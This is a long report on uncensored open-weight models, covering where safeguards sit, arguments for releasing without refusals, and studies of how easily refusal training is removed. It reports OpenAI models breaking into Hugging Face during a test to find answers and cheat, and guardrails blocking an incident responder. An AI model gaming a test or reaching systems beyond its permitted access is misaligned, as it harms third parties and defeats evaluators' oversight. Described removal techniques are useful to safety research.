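# Uncensored open-weight image and language models, and whether restrictions survive release

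## Open-weight models and where their restrictions sit

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer publishes as a file, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Many well-known models are open-weight, including the language models Llama, from Meta, and Qwen, from Alibaba, and the image generators Stable Diffusion and FLUX. Developers usually build in some safeguards against harmful output before release, but users often remove them. People call these modified models "uncensored", along with models that had few safeguards to begin with. They disagree about how much harm uncensored models add to what was already possible, and about what a developer can still promise after release.

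### What the weights are

Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights when the model gets an example wrong. When training stops, the weights hold what the model has learned, and a fairly short program can use them to run the model.

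An open-weight model can be small enough to run on one computer. gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, has 116.8 billion weights, most of which OpenAI rounded to a little over four bits each. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the resulting file as 60.8 GiB, and the model fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs as little as 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have.

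The developer of a closed model keeps the model file on its own servers, where users send requests and get answers back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes several levels of access between closed and fully open. Some models are reachable only through one app, some through code, and some developers also let customers order further training on the developer's servers. Other models have downloadable weights, and the most open are released with their training data and code as well. Most models that people call "open source" come with the weights but not the full training data and code. For example, the European Open Source AI Index found no training code and no list of data sources for the image model FLUX.2 [dev]. These omissions matter to researchers who want to reproduce a model, but hardly at all to someone who wants to run or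 alter one.

Whether a model is open depends on how its developer releases it, not on the underlying technology. Black Forest Labs (2025), for example, sells access to hosted versions of FLUX.2 and offers another version for download.

### How developers make a model and others change it

To make a language model, a developer first collects and cleans an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the developer trains a network to predict how the text continues, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, but does not reliably answer questions or decline to answer them.

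Those habits come from post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does it. OpenAI first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If refusals of harmful requests score higher, the model learns to refuse them, a process called refusal training.

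Most image models use diffusion. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains that developers add noise to pictures and train the network to reverse the process, guided by a text description. To make a new picture, the model starts with noise and removes it until an image that fits the description is left.

Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Someone who wants better pictures of livestock can fine-tune it on photographs of cows. Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, so most hobbyists use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. If the weights of one layer form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix *W*, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* (4,096 × 16) and *A* (16 × 4,096), and the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. *W* holds about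 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Choosing a number larger than 16 allows a richer correction. The correction is stored in a small separate file, called an adapter, which people can share and swap without changing the main model. Hawkins and colleagues found that 20 images, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory can be enough to make an adapter that reproduces a particular person's likeness.

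### Four places for a restriction

In this report, a restriction is any measure meant to stop a model from producing certain content. It can sit in the training data, the model's trained behaviour, the software around the model or the legal terms.

| Place | What it does | Who controls it before release | Who controls it after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves chosen material out, so that the model never learns it | The developer | Nobody can switch it off, but a user can supply the missing material |
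| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline certain requests | The developer | Whoever holds the weights and can retrain or edit them |
| External filter | Checks requests or outputs and blocks some | The developer, or a company running the model | Whoever runs the model |
| Licence | Forbids some uses, or attaches conditions | The developer, who writes the terms | The user, by complying or not; the developer can enforce the terms only against people it can find |

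According to its *FLUX.2 dev* model card, Black Forest Labs used all four kinds of restriction: it filtered the pre-training data, fine-tuned the model for safety, included filters in the download package and attached a non-commercial licence.

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, mainly to remove hazardous knowledge about biology, and reused filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that no downstream user can reactivate a capability the model never learned. They also note that a user can still supply the missing text in the prompt or connect the model to a search tool.

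Refusal training is also stored in the weights, but it mostly changes the model's behaviour and leaves its knowledge in place. Image models can't refuse in words, so the equivalent training makes them fail to draw certain things. Tests on released models have found that the tools used to train this behaviour can also remove it, usually with little effort.

Filters are part of the system built around a model, not the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with an interface, filters and other software. Open-weight developers publish the model, which is why OpenAI released gpt-oss with a "model card" instead of its usual "system card". OpenAI also warned that companies building on gpt-oss may need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. Developers can release filtering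 tools separately. OpenAI has published gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that, as The Decoder reported, applies whatever written policy an organisation gives it and needs no retraining when the policy changes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as very valuable to release alongside open weights, but trivial to disable. A firm that runs an open model for its customers has good reasons to keep the filter on, but a person who wants the forbidden output can run the model without it.

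Licences vary a good deal, even within one model family. Of the two smaller FLUX.2 models called [klein], one carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and the other allows only non-commercial use, The Decoder noted. To download FLUX.2 [dev] from the hosting site Hugging Face, a user must log in, share contact details and click "Agree". The Black Forest Labs licence for the larger [klein] model also makes content filters a condition of use. The company cannot keep a filter in place by technical means, so it requires one by contract. This probably works on businesses with a legal department, but it does not stop a person who is already prepared to break the law with the output.

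The number of restrictions on a downloaded model overstates how well it is protected. From the start, the licence and the filter that runs alongside the model work only if the user cooperates. Refusal training lasts until someone removes it, and that person can then share the modified model. Only filtering the training data leaves a hostile user with missing capabilities to rebuild.

### Modification, monitoring and recall

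Releasing a model's weights gives users control that affects more than any single safeguard. Anyone can modify the model, and nobody can monitor its use centrally or recall it.

Customers of closed providers that sell fine-tuning have also used it to override safety training, and several of the tampering experiments that Casper and colleagues cite ran through such services. But those providers run the training job and can inspect the data or close the account. Developers of open models have no such control once someone has downloaded the weights. Modifying an open model still takes skill and hardware, and for the largest models this is a real barrier. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from modifying them to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, but add that one capable team can strip a model's restrictions and publish the result for everybody else.

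A closed provider can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse in their requests and cut people off. The developer of an open model cannot see who uses it or what they request, and cannot trace an incident back to a user. A company that hosts an open model can still filter and keep logs, but a user who dislikes this can move to a private machine. The lack of monitoring is also one of the main attractions of open weights for legitimate users, who can work with sensitive data without sending it to a third party.

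Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. Hosting sites can delete an open model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual bad actors, but copies on private disks or other sites remain.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update shows the usefulness of being able to recall a model. On Thursday 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which softened much of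 the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the rollback required no action from them.

Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked hosting sites to delete the old one. It could not have changed the instructions or replaced the files on other people's machines, and it would have had no usage records in which to notice the problem. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that attackers could retrain the model and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

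The comparison is limited because the GPT-4o fault was one of manner and judgement, not a dangerous skill that someone might want to keep. Recall also helps only when a developer notices a fault and decides to act, and OpenAI launched the update although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Still, only a closed developer can recall a faulty model, so testing matters much more before an open release.

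### Three kinds of "uncensored" model

Writers use "uncensored" loosely. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, applied the word to any model that can generate any content without filtering. Its list included both Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a community variant of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's own Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. Three cases are worth separating because they have different causes and call for different remedies.

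A base model has no refusal training to remove because it has had no post-training. It is awkward to use, since it continues text instead of following instructions, but fine-tuning can fix that without adding refusals. *AISA* (2026), a paper on defences against prompts that trick models into harmful answers, did this by training Mistral-7B and two generations of Llama on examples of helpfulness and leaving out safety data. The paper describes the result as "minimal alignment rather than active safety removal".

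Other models already have weak restrictions when their developers release them. The developer may have filtered the training data lightly or done little safety training. The strength of these restrictions seems to vary widely between models. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that third-party evaluations found more than ten times fewer serious vulnerabilities in FLUX.2 than in other leading open-weight image models, including some from large technology firms. The exact ratio deserves some suspicion because the company is comparing its own model with its rivals' models.

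The remaining kind, which is what most people now mean by "uncensored", is an official release that a third party has altered so that it stops refusing requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) confines the term to methods that deliberately remove refusal behaviour from the weights, which excludes switching off a filter. Some people fine-tune the model on data without refusals. Others use "abliteration", which suppresses patterns of internal activity associated with refusing, or merge an altered model with another one. The survey found 3,471 such originals on Hugging Face. The boundary with the first kind is unclear, because 10a Labs treats the popular Dolphin family as uncensored models, while *AISA* gives Dolphin's training data as an example of material that merely lacks safety lessons.

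Better refusal training can make the third kind harder to produce, but it has no effect on a base model that the developer publishes alongside the finished one. Removing altered copies from hosting sites doesn't change an official release with weak restrictions. Filtering the training data, by contrast, happens before the base model exists, so any model later built from those weights starts with the same gaps.

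## Why some models are released with few or no restrictions

Some developers leave restrictions out on principle, while others do so to win customers or because safety work is a low priority for them. The public argument over this practice began with image generators in 2022.

### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI, a London start-up, released the image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. The best-known generator at the time, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, ran only on OpenAI's servers, where the company blocked many kinds of prompt. Stable Diffusion could run on a gaming graphics card, and its external filter, which was on by default, could be switched off by editing a line or two of code. Javier Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered the filter later that year and found that it compared each finished picture with a fixed list of concepts and blanked out any that matched too closely. It checked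 for sexual content but not for violence or gore.

Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, told journalists that a few people would always misuse such a tool. He also thought the technology would soon be everywhere, and that it was condescending not to trust the public with it. He held users responsible for acting ethically and legally. The licence accordingly banned illegal uses and harm to minors, and relied on users to comply.

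This works well enough for harms that fall on the user, but badly for a woman whose face a stranger puts on a nude body, since she never agreed to the arrangement. Stability accepted a version of this objection within three months. For version 2.0, released on 24 November 2022, it ran a classifier over the training images and removed those that looked sexual. A model that can draw both children and sexual material can combine them, and Mostaque told users on the chat service Discord that an open model could not have both in it.

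Many users were angry. Some wanted the nudity back. Others complained that the new version could no longer imitate living artists such as Greg Rutkowski, although that was mostly due to a change in the software that interprets prompts. Users also complained, fairly, that the model drew people worse because Stability had filtered out many innocent pictures of them, and Stability conceded this. The classifier scored each image from 0 (surely harmless) to 1 (surely explicit), and Stability had kept only images that scored below 0.1. Two weeks later, in version 2.1, it raised the cut-off to 0.98 for the last stretch of training. Many users stayed with version 1.5, which they had already downloaded. An open developer that tightens its restrictions has to compete with its own earlier releases. A closed developer can avoid this by switching the old model off.

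The same dispute arose again in June 2024, when Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated distorted human bodies and users blamed the filtering of its training data. Even so, the best-known open image models now ship with more restrictions than the first one did. Several of Stable Diffusion's original researchers later founded Black Forest Labs, whose FLUX.2 [dev] has all four kinds of restriction, although users can switch off its filters.

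### Whose values, and whose computer

Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin language models, argued for removing refusals in a widely read 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*. He explains that hobbyists and academics were training chat models such as WizardLM and Vicuna on answers collected from ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the new models learned to refuse on much the same subjects. Nobody in the open-source community had chosen these limits. Hartford thought they followed American popular culture, American law and progressive politics, and he wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have their own model. He argued that this requires someone to first build a model that follows instructions and has no values trained into it, so that each group can add its own, an approach he calls "composable alignment".

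Hartford also argues that a novelist may need a character who tortures and murders, and that erotic role-play between a consenting adult and a computer is legal, as is wanting to know how a bomb works. He says a model should do what its owner wants, as his toaster, car and knife do.

The point about values has held up. Reboot's *AI Alignment Is Censorship* broadens it by calling all alignment a form of content control. Its best example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions. The essay also warns that US government pressure could have similar effects on American models. A user who dislikes DeepSeek's refusals has a good reason to want them removed, and most people outside the Chinese government would probably agree.

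But an argument from pluralism supports many different sets of restrictions rather than no restrictions. Christians and Muslims may want different answers about sex or scripture, but few in either group want a model that helps strangers build bombs. Hartford partly grants this. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public services to resist dangerous questions, and he says that spreading instructions for bombs and methamphetamine is not a worthy goal. But he defends keeping the unrestricted version available to people who look for it, with the user responsible for the results.

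The toaster comparison covers only what owners do to themselves, and societies do restrict cars and knives where other people are at risk. Holding the user responsible also requires finding the user, which is hard when there is no central record of the model's use. The AI newsletter Interconnects, using one of Hartford's models as its example, argued that a label warning of harmful output does not stop people from building products on a model once it is good enough. It called for open developers to close this "harmfulness gap", starting with tests for bias, fairness or alignment on the popular leaderboards.

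AI as Normal Technology's *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argues that refusal training mainly protects everyday users from harm they did not ask for, and does much less against determined adversaries. If so, the worry is more serious. Someone who deliberately downloads an uncensored model would give up little protection, as Hartford supposes, but the customers of an app built on the same model might lose a good deal, and they might not know which model it uses.

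### Leaving moderation to others

Mistral AI, a French start-up with investors, took a similar position. In September 2023 it released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a download link on X, under a licence with almost no conditions. Mistral described the version tuned for chat as a quick demonstration that "does not have any moderation mechanisms", and said it hoped to work with the community on adding guardrails. Critics soon published the model's answers to questions about murder and ethnic cleansing.

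Mistral's defence was that the company building a product should decide what to block, because the maker of a general model cannot know whether it will end up in a children's homework app or a police laboratory. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made a similar argument that autumn in the debate over the European Union's AI Act, which he wanted to regulate applications rather than the underlying models. Mistral's technical paper offered some support. When a short block of safety instructions preceded each conversation, the chat model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in the company's test. It also explained how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a program, while Meta's Llama 2 refused because of the word "kill".

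This is a sensible way to serve businesses, but someone who runs the model at home and wants to cause harm can leave out the safety instructions.

### Tools, search engines and power

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a free program that automates the removal of refusals from open models, takes the argument further than Mistral did. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, he describes AI as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. He says criminals use it because it is a tool, and people use tools in all sorts of ways. He objects that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which he says creates "a stifling intellectual climate". His larger concern is that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, power structures will be locked in forever.

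The political claim is the hardest part to dismiss. AI companies can run their own models internally with fewer restrictions than their customers get, and governments can negotiate special terms. A public that has only the restricted version depends on the good judgement of both. But Weidmann's remedy may not fit the problem, because much of large organisations' advantage comes from computing power and unreleased models, and removing the refusals from a smaller open model provides neither.

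Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism research group in Nebraska that the US government supports, told NPR that altered models can encourage people as well as inform them. Some keep the cheerful manner of an ordinary chatbot and congratulate the user on the idea of building a bomb. Hunter worries most about isolated people whom such a companion could lead further. His account is anecdotal, but it describes a difference between these models and search engines that the word "tool" omits. Developers trained the models to be supportive, and removing the refusals leaves that training in place.

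Hunter also accepts that modified models have legitimate uses, and says police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions cybersecurity research and catching bad actors.

### When refusals block the defenders

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open models, needed a model with few restrictions to investigate an intrusion into its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The system entered through a malicious dataset, ran code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

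Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading models through commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face says that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company's systems. Hugging Face did not name the models that failed, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic.

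OpenAI had caused the attack by accident. According to its *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, OpenAI's models gained internet access while taking a security test called ExploitGym, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions so they could cheat.

Advocates of open models saw the case as proof of their argument. DeepLearning.AI's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* credits the defence to an open model "not hobbled by excessive guardrails". But SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately loosened the guardrails on the models that did the attacking. So although restrictions slowed the defender, loosening them had helped make the attack possible.

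Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The case is also not really about uncensored models in the usual sense, since GLM-5.2 was an official release and Hugging Face did not report altering it. Part of the benefit came from running the model privately, which would also be possible with a model that had well-targeted refusals.

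Closed providers could fix some of this by verifying defenders in advance and relaxing the filters for them. Anthropic had already given selected defenders access to a powerful model under Project Glasswing. Such schemes don't help a small firm that hasn't enrolled before it discovers a break-in, and even an enrolled firm would have to send its stolen passwords to another company.

People disagree about how far one rescue generalises. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can go on to fend off millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A single incident can't settle this, but it does show that blunt refusals can hinder people doing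 security work that everyone wants done.

### Customers, rivals and the price of safety work

Some companies use a lack of restrictions as a selling point. Venice.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees, offers chatbots that it advertises as private and uncensored. In 2025 it worked with Hartford's group on Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition, which the group described as an attempt at the most uncensored version of that Mistral model. The group also published the weights, so people can use the model without becoming Venice customers. The business case is that adults will pay for help with lawful writing and questions that the big providers refuse. The objection is that such a company will also attract people whom the other providers were right to refuse.

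Most developers weigh restrictions against the speed of release. Safety testing takes time, and OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more of it. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For a developer in that position, an extra month of testing uses up a sizeable part of the time in which its model is noteworthy. Restrictions can also make the product worse, as Stability found. And an open developer may doubt that refusal training is worthwhile when, as WYSU reports, Heretic can remove it in as little as a few minutes.

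That last argument is weaker than it looks, because many people will run the official version unmodified, and refusal training protects them from accidents even if someone else has published an altered copy. The argument is a decent reason not to rely on the training to stop criminals, but that doesn't justify skipping it.

Government policy also affects this decision. Open models are part of China's strategy for technological innovation, and *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers think Beijing is weighing this against the security risks. In the United States, a voluntary framework of August 2026 lets the government examine some frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). That could help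 companies trying to catch up by leaving them with fewer obstacles. But some open developers fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. If they are right, careful open developers have a commercial reason to want a review.

### Choice or neglect

Hartford, Weidmann and Venice chose to do without refusals and explained why. Mistral also chose its approach and announced it. It is less clear whether Z.ai's approach was a deliberate choice.

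SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Some of this difference reflects the choice of tasks, because the biology has legitimate uses and a model that refuses a safety organisation's hacking test may well also refuse to help a company investigate a break-in to its own systems.

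"Refused none" also applies only to SaferAI's tasks and does not show that the model would comply with every harmful request. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the same model, GLM-5.2, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June (CAISI, 2026). Z.ai had evidently done some safety work on it. CAISI's full assessment found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which implies that it blocked some. It also appeared potentially harder to trick with hostile prompts than other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

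Z.ai gave no public account of that work, however. The Next Web notes that the company released GLM-5.2 without publishing a safety framework for it. Z.ai also did not answer questions from TechCrunch. It has published nothing like Hartford's essay, so outsiders cannot tell whether it considered refusals in these areas and rejected them or never gave them much attention. Chinese regulation may explain part of the pattern. Stanford researcher Graham Webster says the rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse of hacking or biology, and companies tend to work hardest on what their regulator checks.

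Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the next model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai trained it specifically to find software vulnerabilities and at first gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios reported in August in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company that limits access like this knows that the model is dangerous in the wrong hands. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) described it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as released "without meaningful safeguards". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its restrictions 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The comparison needs some caution because these researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai. If the figures are roughly right, Z.ai recognised the risk and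 limited early access, but did little that would hold up after release.

Neglect is easier to remedy than deliberate choice. Mistral, which released its first chat model with no moderation, has since published Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Developers that never built a filter can now download this one, but Hartford and Weidmann would have no use for it because they want models without restrictions.

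## How well restrictions hold up when released models are modified

Some official releases have few restrictions, but others, such as Llama and gpt-oss, come with substantial refusal training. Researchers have tested how much effort it takes to undo that training, mostly on language models, and have generally been able to remove the refusals. The tests measure different things, though, and some alarming results come from models too damaged to be of much use.

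### Measuring tamper resistance

A model's tamper resistance is the lowest cost of modifying it to comply with a set share of harmful requests while keeping most of its original ability. For example, a test might require the modified model to comply with at least 80% of harmful requests and keep at least 90% of its original ability. Testers choose both thresholds, and someone who fears a single very dangerous answer might set the compliance threshold much lower.

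An invented example shows why all three numbers matter. A model scores 60% on a general exam, and a tester modifies it in three ways.

| Attempt | Cost | Harmful requests it complies with | Exam score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 | 95% | 15% |
| Second | $300 | 40% | 59% |
| Third | $900 | 85% | 56% |

The first attempt broke the model's safeguards for $20 if compliance is the only measure, but the modified model scored just 15%. It had lost most of the ability that made it worth misusing, and its harmful instructions would probably be wrong. The second attempt left the model's ability almost intact, but the model still refused most harmful requests, so a tester who stopped there might call it safe. Only the third attempt passes both thresholds, so the model's tamper resistance is $900 or less.

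It is "or less" because somebody else may find a cheaper way, and no number of failed attempts can rule that out. Claims about new defences have often run into this problem. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of defences often report resistance to hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the best that independent testers have confirmed is several hundred training steps. (One step can cover several examples, so the two counts are not exactly comparable.)

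Casper and colleagues also argue that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, a defence can only raise the cost of removing them, and the increase may be small. They note that even thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-weight model for under $200.

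### Twenty-one models under attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 21 open-weight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

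The team modified each model in nine ways. Some imitated a criminal who wants harmful answers, while two imitated an ordinary developer who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. For each pairing of model and modification, the team ran 40 trials with different settings. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

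The team measured harm with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. An average of 0.74 therefore does not mean that the model complied with 74% of requests.

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Among the models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special hardening, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. The average across the malicious modifications was almost as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker would hardly need to search for the right method. Hossain and colleagues fixed the amount of searching and measured the harm, but did not estimate what an attack would cost. Their results show that a university team could afford to break these models, but don't establish the minimum it would need to spend.

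Some models also had weak restrictions before they were modified. Mistral's chat model scored 0.64 before modification and 0.90 afterwards, so tampering accounted for less than a third of its final score.

The hardened models did little better. The most successful defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the hardened model scored about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with roughly 45% for the ordinary version. Eight points of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The defence therefore achieved little, since a developer could also reduce misuse by releasing a less capable model.

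Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and no defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability. Two defences cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, roughly what guessing would achieve, and the models still gave harmful answers after tampering.

The defences were more useful against a deliberately weakened attack. After the team carefully tuned one of them, a Qwen model's score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of that attack, every tuned defence still left a score of at least 0.82. Some of these methods therefore seem to increase the effort needed for tampering, but only from very little to fairly little.

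Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the harm scores, so a hospital that adapts an open model to its own paperwork could weaken the safeguards by accident. One of the hardened Llama models held up better after harmless changes, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version, but it did no better after malicious changes.

The University of Waterloo's announcement of the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, makes the sample sound more impressive than it was. All 21 models had 8 billion weights or fewer, and the best open models are far larger. The team also ran a smaller set of attacks on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights. Under the same kind of attack, these scored 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for related 8-billion-weight models. Size gave no protection in that range, except that larger models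 need more expensive hardware. The same may not hold for models with a trillion weights, but there is no obvious reason to expect size alone to improve refusals.

The main experiments also covered only refusals, so they do not show what happens when a developer has kept dangerous material out of the training data. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said in the university's announcement that defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe once anyone can modify it. His colleague Sirisha Rambhatla added that closed models may have similar weaknesses and that open ones remain essential to research and accountability.

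### Modified models already in circulation

Hossain and colleagues mostly made their own modified models, whereas Sokhansanj, a researcher and lawyer, tested ones that other people had published on Hugging Face. He gave 50 unsafe prompts to each of 20 modified language models from several families, and to five unmodified models for comparison. The prompts covered topics such as fraud, election disinformation and breaches of European or Chinese rules. Almost all were plain requests with no attempt to trick the model.

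The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%. The increase was largest for requests such as designing a phishing message, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. The increase was smallest for requests for biased material. Model size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion.

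People often quote a lower average for the modified models, 74.1%, from the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which gave 18.8% for the unmodified models. The journal version superseded the preprint a month later. Anyone relying on the exact percentages should also check the two-page correction to the journal version that Sokhansanj published in January 2026.

The gap in compliance between the modified and unmodified models is too large for such details to matter much. The automated grading also looks sound, since the grader agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement about compliance on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers. A more serious problem is that the five unmodified models were not the originals of all 20 modified ones, so some of the gap could reflect his choice of models. One unmodified official DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the requests, about twice the average for its group.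 Partial answers also counted as compliance, and the 50 prompts cannot represent everything a person might ask.

The sample also includes only models that their modifiers chose to share. Sokhansanj found them by searching for words such as "uncensored", and people who ruin a model are presumably less likely to publish it. His 80% figure is therefore a good description of what a downloader gets, but a poor estimate of how often attempts to remove restrictions succeed.

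### When removal damages the model

Removing a model's refusals can also damage its other abilities, sometimes badly. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their condition on ability and looked only for the highest harm score, one Qwen model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. The grader rated its answers as harmful, but a model in that state may be unable to give a criminal practical help. Judged by the harm score alone, the attack would have looked like a complete success.

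The published models that Sokhansanj tested showed much less damage. Errors such as empty replies made up 0.6% of their responses, and another 2.6% were nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words. The unmodified models produced no errors. These figures include only obvious breakdowns, because a fluent answer with a wrong quantity would count as compliance. Sokhansanj concludes that people can remove restrictions without making a model less capable. His test is not enough to show this, because it used only unsafe prompts and did not check whether the models could still do ordinary work.

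The better evidence that restrictions can be removed without much loss of ability is Hossain and colleagues' main result, in which every model became harmful while losing no more than 10% of its exam score. But that result relies on one exam to represent many abilities. The researchers checked the exam against other tests and found that when the exam score fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fell by as much. This does not show that those abilities are preserved whenever the exam score falls by less.

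Modifying a model carelessly may ruin it, and avoiding that damage takes time for trials and testing. This offers some protection against amateurs who modify a model themselves, but little against those who download a version that someone else has modified carefully.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and asked what they could then do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b.

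OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an attacker is far more capable than a hobbyist and could train an existing model much further, but could not build a comparable one from scratch. OpenAI used its own best training methods to simulate this attacker.

With only mild adjustment, the researchers first made a version that refused almost none of the unsafe prompts, and found that it could keep its performance on general tests. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, and tested whether these outperformed OpenAI's closed model o3 and the best open models already available.

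The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level for biology in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A modified gpt-oss that was less capable than o3 in biology would presumably be below that level too.

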